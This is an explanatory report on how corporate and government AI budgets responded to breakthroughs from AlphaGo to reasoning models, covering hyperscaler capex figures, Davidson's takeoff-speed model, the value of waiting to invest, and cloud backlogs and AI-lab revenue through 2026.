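# How AI Budgets Responded to Breakthroughs, from AlphaGo to Reasoning Models

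## What counts as AI spending, and how a response to a breakthrough is measured

Since 2023, a handful of American technology companies have raised their investment in artificial intelligence faster than almost anyone had planned for. Most of the money goes on data centres, which hold the specialised chips that supply compute. Compute is the processing capacity companies use to train AI models and then to run them to answer requests, which is called inference. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, which here means Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Their capital expenditure, or capex, covers long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It came to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. By October 2026, the four companies were forecasting a total of $720–740 billion for the year, according to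 *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

In dollars, this is the largest corporate building programme on record, and it came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The AI Capex Boom* (Slok, 2026) calculates that hyperscaler capex reached 1.4% of American GDP in 2025, already above the telecom boom's 1.2% peak in 2000. But railroad spending once reached a larger share, about 6%, according to an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

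Other breakthroughs hardly changed budgets, including some that researchers celebrated at least as much. When budgets did rise, investors may have realized what the technology was worth, customers may have started paying for it, or each firm may have feared falling behind the others. Choosing between these explanations requires first deciding which spending to count and when to start measuring it.

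### The breakthroughs

Six events recur in arguments about AI budgets:

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Fortune (2016) reported, at a game many experts had thought safe from computers for another decade.
- Mid-2020: GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could pick up a new task from a few written examples without retraining, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).
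- November 2022: ChatGPT put a language model into a conversation that anyone could have for free, in what OpenAI (2022) called a research preview.
- March 2023: GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had landed near the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).
- September 2024: OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one that produces long intermediate working before it answers), did better the longer it trained and also the longer it worked on each question, as OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* described.
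- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model could learn such reasoning largely by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and released the model for anyone to download.

The six events differ in kind. AlphaGo and GPT-3 were research results, while ChatGPT was a product and a modest technical advance. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, so the capability existed for months before the public could use it. Measuring the response from the training run therefore gives a longer lag than measuring it from the launch.

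The events also called for different amounts of hardware. A Go program gave cloud companies little reason to buy hundreds of thousands of servers, but the finding behind o1 gave them one, at least in theory, because every answer could now use more compute. Within days, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the finding as a sign of heavy, continuing spending on inference in addition to training costs.

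### Which money

Companies do not all count capex in the same way. On its earnings calls, Microsoft includes new finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) and equipment it has not yet paid for. Meta includes only the repayments on such leases. Alphabet and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, report only cash payments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used regulatory filings to build a consistent measure for the four hyperscalers and Oracle, adding the value of new finance leases to cash payments for property and equipment. This measure leaves out operating leases, the more ordinary kind of rental, so it understates the capacity the firms control.

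To compare spending with the cash the firms earn, Epoch AI instead left out leases altogether, because a company pays little cash when it signs one. Both approaches are sensible, but they give different totals for the same companies in the same quarter.

None of these totals isolates AI, and the companies do not publish the split. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) collects what executives said about 2025. Microsoft cited about $80 billion for AI-enabled data centres, though these were also to run other cloud applications. Amazon said that the "vast majority" of more than $100 billion would go toward AI. Alphabet's finance chief said only that most of its $75 billion would go to technical infrastructure (servers and data centres), which ordinary cloud storage and search also need. CreditSights, an outside analyst, estimated the AI share at about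 75%, or some $450 billion, in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, which implies a total near $600 billion. The companies' own forecasts have since passed $700 billion, so the dollar figure is out of date even if the share holds.

Corporate AI spending is also concentrated in very few companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) followed 510 large American firms from 2016 to 2025 and found that the surge in technology capex occurred at fewer than half a dozen of them, within two years. Across the whole sample, firms that used AI more deeply did not have significantly higher capex.

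Research budgets and pay appear separately from capex in a company's accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues note that an AI lab's largest costs are talented staff and compute. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute from cloud companies. Firms can respond to a breakthrough much sooner through pay than through construction, because they can outbid rivals for researchers without waiting for building permits. A record that covers only capex would miss this response.

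Adding together start-up funding, lab research budgets and hyperscaler capex would count some dollars two or three times. Amazon records capex when it buys servers, and when OpenAI rents those servers to train a model, national statisticians record the rent as investment in research. Venture funding and other stakes in start-ups add to the double counting. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, so some of the money presumably came back as cloud revenue.

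The cost of the largest training run is a narrower figure still, though people often quote it as if it were the full cost of competing in AI. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing a modern rack of 72 AI chips, with its share of building and cooling, at about $4.5 million, and the yearly rent for an equivalent rack at $6.6–10.1 million. A training run that occupied the rack for three months would therefore cost around $1.7–2.5 million at rental prices, but the owner would have to spend the full $4.5 million first and could use the rack for other work afterwards. This is why capex can rise even as training runs get cheaper.

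Government AI spending figures are confusing mostly because they differ in how firmly the money is committed. A pledge is a sum that a government announces, often spread over many years and sometimes including private money. An appropriation is a sum that a legislature has voted into law, and an outlay is money the treasury has paid. Comparing a ten-year pledge with one year of company capex makes government spending look too large, because the company has already spent the capex.

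### From announcement to working compute

The response lag is the time from a breakthrough to one of four stages in the reaction to it: announcement, commitment, recorded spending or working compute.

Announcements are the earliest response and the least binding, since companies can take them back. Listed companies issue guidance, their own public forecasts of revenue or capex, and most update it every quarter, so a changed view can become public within three months. According to Fitzgerald's record, Alphabet forecast 2026 capex of $175–185 billion in January and had raised that to $195–205 billion by July.

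A commitment is a signed contract, and a company's commitments can be far larger than the spending recorded in its accounts. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that had not yet begun. Alphabet's recorded capex for the first nine months of the year was about $132 billion, a seventh of the purchase commitments. Those contracts run past 2031 and cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so the whole sum should not be counted as AI spending.

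Most people measure AI spending by recorded spending, the capex in company accounts, but this is slow to reflect a breakthrough. In Vanguard's series, hyperscaler capex fell slightly in the first full year after ChatGPT, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Someone looking only at annual capex at the end of 2023 would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on spending.

Working compute comes last, when the chips are running in a powered building. The timing of this stage depends on suppliers and builders, whose delays can also affect the spending figures. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Its recorded spending will be lower even though it had not decided to buy less. Meta's example spans several years. It has agreed to fund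 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Texas and Louisiana, but it will not start paying rent on them until 2028 and 2029 respectively.

How fast a company responded depends on which stage of spending is measured. The same decision may lead to an announcement within weeks, a contract within months, most of the capital spending after a year or more, and the last of the compute after several years. Accounts that disagree about a company's speed may well be describing the same response. Some stages may also come before the breakthrough. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so part of what looks like its response was already under way.

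### Growth rates and doubling times

AI spending has grown so steeply that a doubling time is often easier to picture than a percentage. For a steady yearly growth rate, the doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of one plus the rate. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives growth of 70% a year for the four hyperscalers and Oracle. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 divided by 0.531, or 1.31 years, which means spending doubles in just under 16 months and quadruples in a little over two and a half years. Epoch's fuller analysis puts the rate at 72%, with a 90% confidence interval from 66% to 78%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 14 to 16 months.

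The choice of period affects measured growth far more. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four hyperscalers spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Spending would double in about 14 months at the yearly rate and in 10 to 11 months at the quarterly rate. Both rates are correct, but the quarterly one can change a lot depending on when a large shipment arrives.

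The 70% figure is also limited as evidence about breakthroughs because Epoch fitted its curve to data starting in the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The curve shows how fast spending grew after the release, which is what Epoch set out to measure. We would need to compare this with earlier years to tell whether growth sped up at that point, and whether GPT-4 had anything to do with it.

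### Attributing spending to one event

That comparison is difficult because hyperscaler capex was already rising before ChatGPT, from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022 in Vanguard's series, or about 28% a year. If capex had stayed at its 2022 level, $257 billion of the $416 billion spent in 2025 would be extra. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have reached about $334 billion by 2025, leaving about $82 billion extra. The second assumption also implies that spending in 2023 was some $50 billion below trend, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT set off an immediate boom. Both baselines are reasonable, but the resulting estimates of extra spending differ by a factor of three, and we can't determine from the accounts which is right. The pandemic years may also be a poor guide to normal growth.

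Epoch AI faced the same difficulty when it estimated American investment in AI data centres. For computers and related equipment, it extended the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP to the present and attributed any spending above it to AI. The excess tracks imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives the estimate some support. But Epoch acknowledges that ordinary business purchases may account for part of the excess, or that firms may have cut other computer spending to make room for AI, in which case the estimate is too low. Even with a good estimate of AI investment, we would not know which event caused it.

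The sample is also small, with only six breakthroughs in nine years, and they overlap. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, which is shorter than most companies' budget cycle, so annual data can't separate their effects. The same is true of o1 and R1. Interest rates complicate the comparison further. American rates rose steeply through 2022 and into 2023, which discouraged spending just as ChatGPT gave firms a reason to invest, and the Federal Reserve began cutting them in September 2024, the month o1 appeared. Low rates were evidently not enough on their own to raise budgets much, since AlphaGo and GPT-3 arrived when borrowing was cheap and still had little effect.

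The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened after 2022 without ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues decline to make any causal claim even with ten years of data on hundreds of firms, and a comparison of six events has far less data. The remaining evidence is circumstantial: the order in which things happened, the reasons executives gave at the time, and the differences between firms or countries that saw the same breakthrough but did not all spend.

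## The view that a breakthrough makes investors wake up suddenly

One explanation for the surge is that investors, firms or governments with large budgets did not take AI seriously until a breakthrough convinced them of its economic or strategic value, and they then raised spending sharply. Forecasters call this moment the wake-up. Before it, there is a spending overhang, a gap between what they spend on AI and what they could quickly spend. When the overhang is large, spending can rise very fast because the money is already available.

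The most detailed version comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published. Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to 100%. Spending was one of his inputs, and his longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains how he estimated it.

### Why money might arrive quickly

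The argument starts from what AI could be worth. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so Davidson values AI that could do 20% of cognitive work at about $10 trillion a year. In a second calculation, the displaced workers move to the remaining 80% of tasks and output rises by a quarter, or about $20 trillion. Both figures are rough, but he thinks AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year well before it matches humans at everything.

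The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the yearly revenue of the semiconductor industry at $550 billion and the market for AI chips at about $20 billion. Davidson guessed that firms spent another $10–100 billion on people writing advanced AI software. Investment in AI was therefore between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the yearly value he thought AI could create.

Davidson attributes this gap to disbelief. He argues that governments, chip manufacturers and investors knew AI mattered but acted as if it would be worth far less than it could be. If that is why they spent so little, convincing evidence should make them spend more. This would happen at the latest when AI was producing trillions of dollars of value, but he expected it much sooner, once impressive demonstrations made it obvious that AI could take over large amounts of office work.

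The estimates of value and spending could each be wrong by a factor of ten, and the gap between them would probably remain. The weaker step is inferring from the gap that investors don't believe in AI's potential, because an investor can understand what AI might be worth and still have good reasons to hold back. Suppose that in 2022 an investor accepted the figure of $10 trillion a year, gave AI a 10% chance of reaching it, and expected AI developers to keep 5% of the value while customers got the rest. The expected return to all developers together would be $50 billion a year, which is about what the world was already spending. A breakthrough that raised the odds to 50% would justify five times as much spending. But the investor couldn't learn from any demonstration of what AI can do whether developers could keep more than 5%.

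Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* has since included both considerations in economic simulations. In one setting, investors are unsure how much work AI will be able to automate. In another, developers don't capture the full value of their research. Investment is lower in both settings, but the simulations still produce explosive growth around the point of full automation, so AI still matters in the long run. Low spending is therefore poor evidence that investors don't believe in AI's potential.

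### Jones's forecast after GPT-3

The view also requires that firms already have the money. In July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that they did. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, and thought this would take months.

Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. He rounded the total for all three to $100 billion, so a $1 billion project would take 1% of it. The self-driving car company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he considered much further from market. He thought executives only had to stop seeing language models as blue-sky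 research and start asking how soon they would turn a profit.

Jones also listed obstacles that money alone might not remove. For a forecast measured in months, the most serious was hardware. The chips behind GPT-3 came to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a project 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's sales. Several companies trying this at once could exhaust the supply, and manufacturers could not expand production within months. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might also require new algorithms. Research on scaling suggested that the gains from larger models might start to fade at only about three times GPT-3's compute, although Jones suspected that this limit came from the short passages of text used in the experiments.

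Another obstacle Jones raised was that companies had no patent-like protection for trained models. If many of them built similar ones, competition could push profits toward zero and remove the reason to spend $1 billion. He doubted that this would matter while there were so many human-run systems to replace. This is the same problem as the investor's 5% above, and he may have dismissed it too quickly.

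Jones conceded nine months later that events had fallen well short of his forecast, but the discussion under his post had already raised a difficulty for the whole view. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and had far more money than OpenAI. One reader asked why it hadn't already built something bigger. The writer Gwern replied that researchers at Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's did. By his account, Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with the human brain as a guide. He thought both had seen the evidence and interpreted it differently, and he expected them to explain GPT-3 away.

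Another commenter pointed to carmakers, who could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric but were very slow to switch. If large companies generally behave like this, an overhang can last for years after the evidence appears. Proponents of the wake-up view then need to explain why some evidence persuades executives and other evidence does not.

### Davidson's growth rates

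Davidson's model is more cautious than Jones's forecast, since it limits how fast spending can grow even after everyone is convinced. He splits spending on the largest training run into two parts:

spending on the largest run = worldwide spending on compute × the share of the world's compute in that run

His central estimates for what happens after wake-up, with the range he considered plausible for worldwide spending, are as follows.

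| After wake-up | Davidson's rate | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on compute | 22% | 1.25 times | 3.2 years |
| Low end of the plausible range | 10% | 1.11 times | 6.9 years |
| High end of the plausible range | 40% | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Share of compute in the largest run | 75% | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Spending on the largest run, at first | 97% | 2.6 times | 9 months |
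| Spending on the largest run, later | 22% | 1.25 times | 3.2 years |

These are instantaneous rates, which assume that growth compounds continuously. At a rate *g*, a quantity grows by a factor of *e*^*g* in a year, so 40% means 1.49 times, not 1.40. Davidson uses them because when two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. The 97% for the largest run is the sum of 22% and 75%. The 70% a year that Epoch AI measured for hyperscaler capex would be 53% on this scale.

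Davidson also uses "spending" in an unusual way, to stand for the number of chips produced worldwide. He expected that after wake-up buyers would want more chips than manufacturers could make, so he asked how fast production could grow. He counts improvements in each chip separately and ignores price rises, so his figures can differ from those in company accounts. If the number of chips grew by 25% in a year and shortages pushed prices up by 50%, buyers would pay almost 90% more, but Davidson's measure would show growth of 25%.

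To estimate how fast production could grow, the *Takeoff speeds report* looks for cases in which an industry expanded under very strong demand:

- TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, increased its revenue at a rate of 14% from 2011 to 2021 and 29% from 2019 to 2021. A single company can take customers and experts from its rivals, which a whole industry can't do, but demand after wake-up would be stronger than anything TSMC had seen. Davidson took 15–30% from this.
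- Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew at 20–45%. Governments achieved this partly by refitting existing factories, which wouldn't work for advanced chips, and the chip supply chain is far more complicated. He took 20–30%.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the industry could double its number of factories in that time, production would grow at 14–35%. Davidson thought this assumption was aggressive and took 10–25%.

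The midpoints of his three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. He left the semiconductor industry's revenue growth of 6–18% out of the average because he considered it the least informative figure, since ordinary demand had limited it. He thought growth below 10% was too slow for a world trying its best to make chips, and growth above 40% was too fast for such a complex process.

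The share of compute in the largest run can grow faster because it only requires moving chips from other uses. Davidson thought the largest known run in 2022 could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times before it used about 10% of the world's compute, which he considered a realistic maximum. He expected ordinary growth in training runs to shrink this room to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. So the longer labs keep scaling up before investors wake up, the smaller the jump they can make afterwards.

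Davidson is inconsistent about how fast the share would grow. The 97% relies on a rate of 75%, but elsewhere he guesses that the share would rise tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%. At that rate, spending on the largest run would initially grow at 132%, multiplying by 3.7 each year instead of 2.6. He also thinks a hundredfold increase in one year is conceivable, for example if one company bought most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia.

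With the central figures, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million at wake-up to $1.8 billion three years later. If the share had room to grow only tenfold, it would have reached its limit by then, and growth in spending would slow to 22% a year, the rate at which the world could add chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, worldwide spending can keep growing at this pace until it reaches 10% of world output.

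In the model, wake-up also raises the annual growth rate of research spending, from about 4% to 17% for hardware and from 20% to 25% for software, but it doesn't cause an immediate jump in the level of spending. Davidson worried that this was too conservative for hardware research, where he thought a one-time jump was plausible. He described all the central estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The 22% is an average of three analogies, two of which he thought could be too generous.

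### What triggers the wake-up

In the simulation, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, even if they haven't yet. Davidson equates 1% of cognitive tasks with about $500 billion a year, so at 6% AI could do about $3 trillion of work a year.

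This trigger is hard to meet. In 2023 Davidson judged that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks, based on market estimates of $10–100 billion. By that standard, ChatGPT and GPT-4 should not have caused a wake-up, and his original inputs put the wake-up in about 2034. In his written argument, however, demonstrations could convince people much earlier than in the simulation.

One objection is that 6% is arbitrary. Nobody can observe the day AI passes it, and there's no clear reason investors should change their minds at 6% rather than 2% or 15%. They also wouldn't all change their minds at once. A fund manager can buy shares the same afternoon, but a chip manufacturer has to believe that demand will still be there when a new factory opens several years later. If their thresholds differ, total spending accelerates gradually and there may be no sharp break.

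Davidson acknowledges this weakness, writing that the model leaves out the incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up. He names demonstrations that attract outside investors and AI companies reinvesting their product earnings as two possible causes of the faster growth. Only the demonstrations fit the idea of a sudden realisation, since reinvestment requires paying customers. Even a surge that matched his growth rates perfectly would not show which of the two had caused it.

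*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation and the economy, makes investment respond to conditions within the model instead of using a switch. This approach is more common in economics and removes the need to pick a threshold. But it would poorly describe the behaviour behind the wake-up view, in which executives ignore good evidence for years and then change their minds in a month.

The date of wake-up in Davidson's simulation also depends on an assumption about how hard the last tasks are to automate. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need *G* = 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to train as an AI able to do 20% of them. The code sets the requirement for 5% of tasks at the requirement for 20% divided by *G*^(2.5/7). If someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought,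 but doesn't change their estimate for the easiest 20%, the requirement for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12 and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier. It is hard to see why investors would get excited sooner because the last tasks were harder to automate.

An update in 2025 kept the structure of the model but changed its inputs. Based on newer data from Epoch AI, it assumed that effective compute in the largest training runs grew about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. It also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated compute for full automation by a factor of 5,000. Together these changes moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030, and the predicted date of wake-up, which the update tied to the automation of 20% of AI research tasks, to between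 2025 and 2028. The update called the period between wake-up and full automation "crunch time".

The update did not change the growth rate of worldwide chip spending after wake-up, but roughly doubling that rate, from 19% to 40% a year as a share of world output, made takeoff only about four months faster. The new data are more of a problem for the idea of a sudden break at wake-up. Davidson had expected effective compute in the largest run to grow about fivefold a year just after wake-up, but the growth in the update was 12-fold even before the trigger.

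A reviewer of Davidson's work wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the report was close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, but warned that the form of its equations could be completely wrong. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had validated the model, and suggested starting it in 2012 to see whether it reproduced the next ten years of AI progress. A similar test for budgets would check whether a wake-up rule chosen in advance would have picked out the right year.

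### What the view predicts

If the view is right, spending should visibly break from its earlier trend soon after convincing evidence appears. Continued growth at the old rate, about 28% a year for the hyperscalers, would not count as a break. The break should appear first in the largest training runs, because a lab can move existing chips to a new project long before anyone can build more.

The evidence that causes the break should be about what AI can do. Budgets should therefore rise before AI brings in much revenue, and executives should explain the increase by talking more about capabilities than about customer orders. Firms with similar amounts of cash that see the same demonstration should also respond at about the same time. If only some of them do, disbelief may still be the reason, but the demonstration alone can't explain the timing.

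After the break, supply should limit spending. Chip prices should rise, manufacturers should build up long backlogs, and companies should spend less than they planned because they can't get equipment or power. If chips are readily available and companies still raise their budgets slowly, they are probably waiting for something other than proof that AI works.

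## The view that budgets follow paying customers

Another explanation for the surge is that companies raise spending once customers have shown that they will pay for AI. Sales give companies early evidence of who will buy the technology, how much they will use and what price they will pay, which a demonstration of its abilities does not provide.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centres and power by the end of the decade as AI revenue grew. In October 2026, after Alphabet's shares fell on its quarterly results, the independent technology analyst Luke Lango argued that the company had trouble paying for its data centres but no shortage of demand (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Lango may be right about the demand, but budgets can still rise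 for other reasons while demand is strong.

### From users to data centres

The process starts when people try a free product. If millions do, they evidently find it useful, but they might not pay for it. Revenue shows that some will, although most of them can stop the next month. With multi-year contracts, a cloud company knows roughly how much capacity it will have to supply. If its data centres are already full, it has to turn business away until it builds more. By the time it commits to new capex, which it can't easily reverse, it has answered most of the questions about demand that a demonstration leaves open.

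Most of these steps appear in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, rose 40% in a quarter. Revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models was almost nine times as high as a year earlier. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, and finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said the company was increasing capital spending to meet it.

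Investors' preferences also give executives a reason to describe spending this way. Alphabet and Meta both raised their capex forecasts that day, but Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% in after-hours trading while Meta's fell more than 6% (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). Alphabet could point to cloud customers, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an analyst that his company first builds products for billions of people and later works on making money from them.

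### The value of waiting

Companies might hold back until they see demand because, when they can't undo an investment, waiting may let them learn something that saves them from a mistake. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has no resale value. If demand turns out to be strong, its future profits are worth $16 billion today, and if demand is weak they are worth $6 billion. The company can build now, or it can wait a year, find out which it is, and build only if demand is strong. A dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 of a dollar now. With *p* as the probability of strong demand, the two choices are worth, in billions of dollars:

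build now = 16*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − 10 = 10*p* − 4

wait a year = *p*(16 − 10) / 1.1 = 5.45*p*

| Chance of strong demand | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion | Wait |
| 70% | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion | Wait |
| 90% | $5.0 billion | $4.9 billion | Build |

Building now makes money on average once the chance of strong demand passes 40%, but it becomes more profitable than waiting only when the chance reaches 88%. Between those two points, a company can believe in AI, expect a profit and still be right to wait. If an impressive demonstration raises the chance from 50% to 70%, the company spends nothing. If a year of good sales then raises it to 90%, the company spends the full $10 billion. Its spending jumps even though its confidence rose gradually, so we can't tell from a sudden jump alone whether a company had just recognized AI's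 potential or had been waiting for customers.

A contract can have the same effect without changing anyone's opinion of the odds. With the odds still at 50%, building now would be slightly better than waiting if a customer guaranteed enough business to make the weak case worth $9.5 billion.

The example assumes that the company loses only a year's interest by waiting. If a rival took some of its customers during that year, the strong case might fall from $16 billion to $12 billion. At even odds, waiting would then be worth only $0.9 billion, and the company should build at once. Fear of competitors can therefore cancel the value of waiting.

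### Cloud backlogs

The best evidence for this view is the cloud companies' backlogs, the business that customers have signed for but the companies haven't yet delivered. At the end of September 2025, Google Cloud had a backlog of $155 billion and Amazon's cloud unit had one of $200 billion, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). Microsoft reported $392 billion across all its commercial business, almost twice as much as two years earlier.

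Google's backlog then tripled in six months. The table compares it with Google Cloud's revenue and Alphabet's total capex.

| Quarter | Backlog at end of quarter | Cloud revenue | Alphabet capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $155 billion | $15.2 billion | $24.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $462 billion | $20.0 billion | $35.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $568 billion (whole company) | $30.7 billion | $51.4 billion |

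Part of the backlog's increase to $462 billion came from orders for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which it had begun to sell for customers to install in their own data centres. But Ashkenazi said that most of the backlog was ordinary cloud contracts, and that Google expected to turn just over half of the total into revenue within 24 months.

The order of events partly fits the customer view. The backlog grew fastest in the first six months, and cloud revenue grew faster in the next six. Capex growth, however, slowed from 49% in the first period to 44% in the second, so the new contracts did not speed it up. When Alphabet announced the $462 billion, it raised its 2026 capex forecast by only $5 billion, which Ashkenazi attributed to the purchase of Intersect, an energy and data centre developer. The larger response was in the following year's budget. According to Gerut, by October capex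 was expected to be $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. A lag of about a year is plausible for a company that needs land, power and chips before it can build.

In April 2026, Microsoft also expected to lack the capacity to meet all demand for the rest of the year, even with its planned spending.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI labs are among the largest customers behind these backlogs. Their own sales give a more direct measure of what people will pay for AI.

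Anthropic usually announces its run rate, a projection of yearly revenue from recent sales. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews item quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The run rate was $1 billion in January 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. It was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company statements that Willison collected.

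Anthropic's accounts support these projections, although such figures can overstate a fast-growing company's revenue. A run rate of $47 billion implies $11.8 billion a quarter, and the company's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

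OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says the figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public.

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 shows how revenue can lead a company to order compute for later years. On the day it reported the $30 billion run rate, Anthropic also announced a compute deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. The Deep Dive described the deal as a response to surging demand. More than 1,000 businesses were each spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, over twice as many as in February. Under the deal, Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 to 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

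### Contracts with AI labs

Sceptics object that a backlog is poor evidence of demand if much of it comes from AI labs that the same cloud companies help to finance. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Oracle's backlog more than tripled to $455 billion in 2025, largely because of AI labs, and included a commitment from OpenAI of $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The contract in the example above made building worthwhile by guaranteeing a minimum amount of business, but such a guarantee only holds if the customer can pay.

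Google replies that demand is much broader. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, Haranas (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, cited more than 100 significant TPU customers, including banks and other large businesses. But a count of customers doesn't show how much each has ordered, and a few labs could still account for most of the money. Usage is a more useful measure. In early 2026, Google's cloud customers were using 45% more than they had first committed to, and a company has little reason to exceed its commitment unless it needs the capacity.

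A better reply is that some labs earn the money themselves. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so customers were covering its running costs, including compute. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. The objection is stronger for OpenAI, which spent about $21 billion more than it earned in 2025 and needed investors to pay for much of its compute.

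### Orders placed ahead of revenue

The other objection is that companies order so much capacity, years before they have the revenue to pay for it, that they can hardly be described as waiting for demand. Anthropic's prospectus listed $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover that spending.

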